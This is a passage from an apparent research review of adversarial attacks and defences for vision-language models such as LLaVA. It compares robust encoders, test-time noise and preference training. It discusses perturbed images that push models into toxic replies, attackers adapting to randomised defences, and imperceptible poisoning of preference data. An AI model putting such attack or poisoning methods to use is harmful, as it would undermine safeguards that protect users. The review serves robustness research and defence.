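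Malik and colleagues tested AdPO on COCO and VQAv2 with the strong attack at 4/255 and 8/255. They found that it did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, but described the two as similarly limited under this attack. This partly supplies the comparison missing from AdPO's own papers, in which one group runs the same attack on both encoders. The results support ranking AdPO above FARE, but not the impression that preference training had made models far more robust. The study cites the April 2025 version of AdPO, so it doesn't settle whether the much higher VQAv2 scores in the conference version can be reproduced.

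### When adversarial training backfires

The last row of the table shows the results of adversarially training LLaVA itself, with three steps of PGD at 4/255 for each example. When started from AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised question-answering accuracy under attack by 4.3 points and captioning scores under attack by 1.9 CIDEr points, but slightly reduced performance on clean images.

The same training failed when it started from plain CLIP. The caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while both scores under the strong attack stayed at about zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that this kind of training requires a robust encoder.

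The encoder was frozen in these runs, which probably explains much of the damage. If an attack makes a fork look like a knife to the encoder, the language model receives the features of a knife and is trained to answer "fork". It can't repair the features, so it can improve only by guessing from the text or giving the visual features less weight. An unsound stability pair has the same fault, except that here the evidence is lost in the encoder and is still present in the image. FARE and AdPO also start from plain CLIP but train the encoder, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training fails whenever it starts there.

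Training the robust encoder along with the rest of the model lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, so the encoder lost some of the robustness it had gained in pretraining.

The robust models still recognise objects slightly less well than plain CLIP. On POPE, the average F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial training. These scores show better grounding only in comparison with other robust encoders, though Malik and colleagues present them as evidence that training for robustness improves grounding.

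Another of their tests shows one of the warning signs. They used perturbed images to push the models into toxic replies to about 1,200 harmful prompts. With plain CLIP, the number of toxic replies fell from 573 at a budget of 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. The best attack should do at least as well with a larger budget, so the attack at 64/255 was probably not the best available. The two models built on AdvXLCLIP-L produced far fewer toxic replies, between 196 and 272 at every budget tested, but these counts are also lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. FARE gave protection at 16/255, with 274 toxic replies, but not at 128/255, where it produced 626, more than plain CLIP's 541.

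### Adding noise at test time

Training a robust encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image just before passing it to LLaVA with plain CLIP. Under the strong attack, this raised the model's scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models and hardly affected its performance on clean images.

The paper explains the effect by comparing features. An attacked image's features had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean original, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding noise raised the similarity to 0.71. The perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, and noise disrupts that pattern more than it disrupts the visible content.

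A random defence can make the attacker's gradients unreliable, so the result depends heavily on the strength of the attack. In the harder version of the test, the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The defence still helped. But averaging over a few copies leaves a good deal of randomness in the gradient, and halving that randomness takes four times as many copies. An attacker who used more copies could therefore defeat the defence.

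Malik and colleagues acknowledge that noise doesn't help against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and they recommend it only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know how the system processes its images. That use is reasonable because adding noise takes almost no computation, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is robust.

Changing the prompt helped much less. Earlier work found that it could help to warn the model that the image might be perturbed, or to put random text before the question. Under the stronger attack, these changes brought only marginal gains for LLaVA with plain CLIP.

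### What the preference methods can claim

The checklist removes most robustness claims about preference training on perturbed images, usually because no one ran an attack on the trained model.

| Method | Relevant test | Claim that stands |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO, V-DPO, Image-DPO, SymMPO, NaPO | No optimised attack | Better scores on tests of hallucination or language bias |
| MBPO | Attacks used only to produce training data | Attacked images yield more useful rejected answers than noisy ones |
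| P²-DPO | Gaussian noise, as in training | Somewhat better resistance to that noise |
| B-APO | Noise, JPEG compression and reworded questions | A small lead over NaPO under these changes |
| AdPO | Optimised attacks on the whole model | Better resistance than FARE, with little loss on clean images |

Wang and colleagues designed mDPO to reduce hallucination, and Zhang and colleagues tested NaPO for bias and invented objects. Reading their results in the first row as evidence about attacks, because the training data contained altered images, is a mistake in interpretation rather than a flaw in the experiments.

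*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) introduces OPPO, which trains a model to prefer an answer more strongly as the visual evidence for it gets stronger. Its theoretical analysis suggests a positive lower bound on how sensitive the model is to changes in that evidence. This bound does not guarantee robustness to attack, which would require an upper bound on how much the answer can change under any small perturbation. A model could have both properties, since the first concerns relevant evidence and the second concerns irrelevant changes.

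A more specific problem with P²-DPO's noise test is that the model has already trained on the corruptions in the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend using corruptions to check defences that are supposed to work generally, but only if the model hasn't trained on them.

AdPO meets several items on the checklist. Liu and colleagues state the budget and norm, attack the whole LLaVA model, and test with a different attack from the one they use in training. AdPO also adds no rounding or noise at test time, so it has no obvious source of useless gradients, though adversarial training can sometimes produce them by accident. The independent test by Malik and colleagues reduces the main doubt, which was about the strength of the attack.

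A method that uses preference pairs can make an encoder harder to attack than FARE does, but it is still unclear how much of this improvement comes from the preferences themselves. Robust accuracy alone also can't show that the model uses the image better, because perturbing the image has no effect on a model that ignores it.

### Older models and newer tests

Nearly all the detailed attack results concern LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. It remains popular because its parts are public, it takes little compute to run, and earlier results exist for comparison. But newer models process images differently, and an attack or defence tuned to CLIP's encoder may not transfer to them.

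*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a defence, R-Adapt, on Qwen3-VL-8B, which doesn't use CLIP's encoder. R-Adapt needs only 2,000 adversarial examples made for that encoder. The paper reports exceptional robustness on 300 COCO images against a 300-step attack at 16/255, even though training used a budget of only 4/255. This is encouraging for newer designs, but R-Adapt isn't a preference method, and high robustness at four times the training budget should be checked with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

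Qwen3-VL-8B is small and about a year old. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable, and none of the defence experiments described here includes them. Outsiders can't compute gradients for a model whose parameters are secret, so they have to query it or transfer perturbations from other models. Such attacks are common. Of the 65 studies of attacks on multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume no access to the model's internals and 16 assume full access. Attacks without such access can reveal a weakness in a closed model, but their failure is poor evidence that the model is robust, because an attack with full access, which only the developers can test, might still succeed.

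### Where preference images come from

In the methods described so far, the people training the model use perturbed images as a tool. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, found that imperceptibly altered training images can also misdirect preference training, even when every label is right. Most projects judge the quality of preference data by checking that the chosen answer is better, but that check is therefore not enough to make the data safe.

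Developers can't reliably spot tampering by looking at the images, so they need to know where each image came from. The risk is greatest for images that outsiders contribute or that come from collections merged from many sources. A developer can record the source of every file, store a cryptographic fingerprint to detect later changes, and replace contributed copies with originals from a trusted source where possible. A fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken, so the developer has to take it from a copy they already have reason to trust.

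Projects that perturb images on purpose need an additional record of how they altered each image. In their data, a small difference between an image and its original is normal, so the difference alone isn't a sign of a problem. If the project keeps the original, the code, the settings and the random seed, someone else can regenerate the altered image and check that it matches. Accepting only original images from outside and making all the alterations in-house is safer still.
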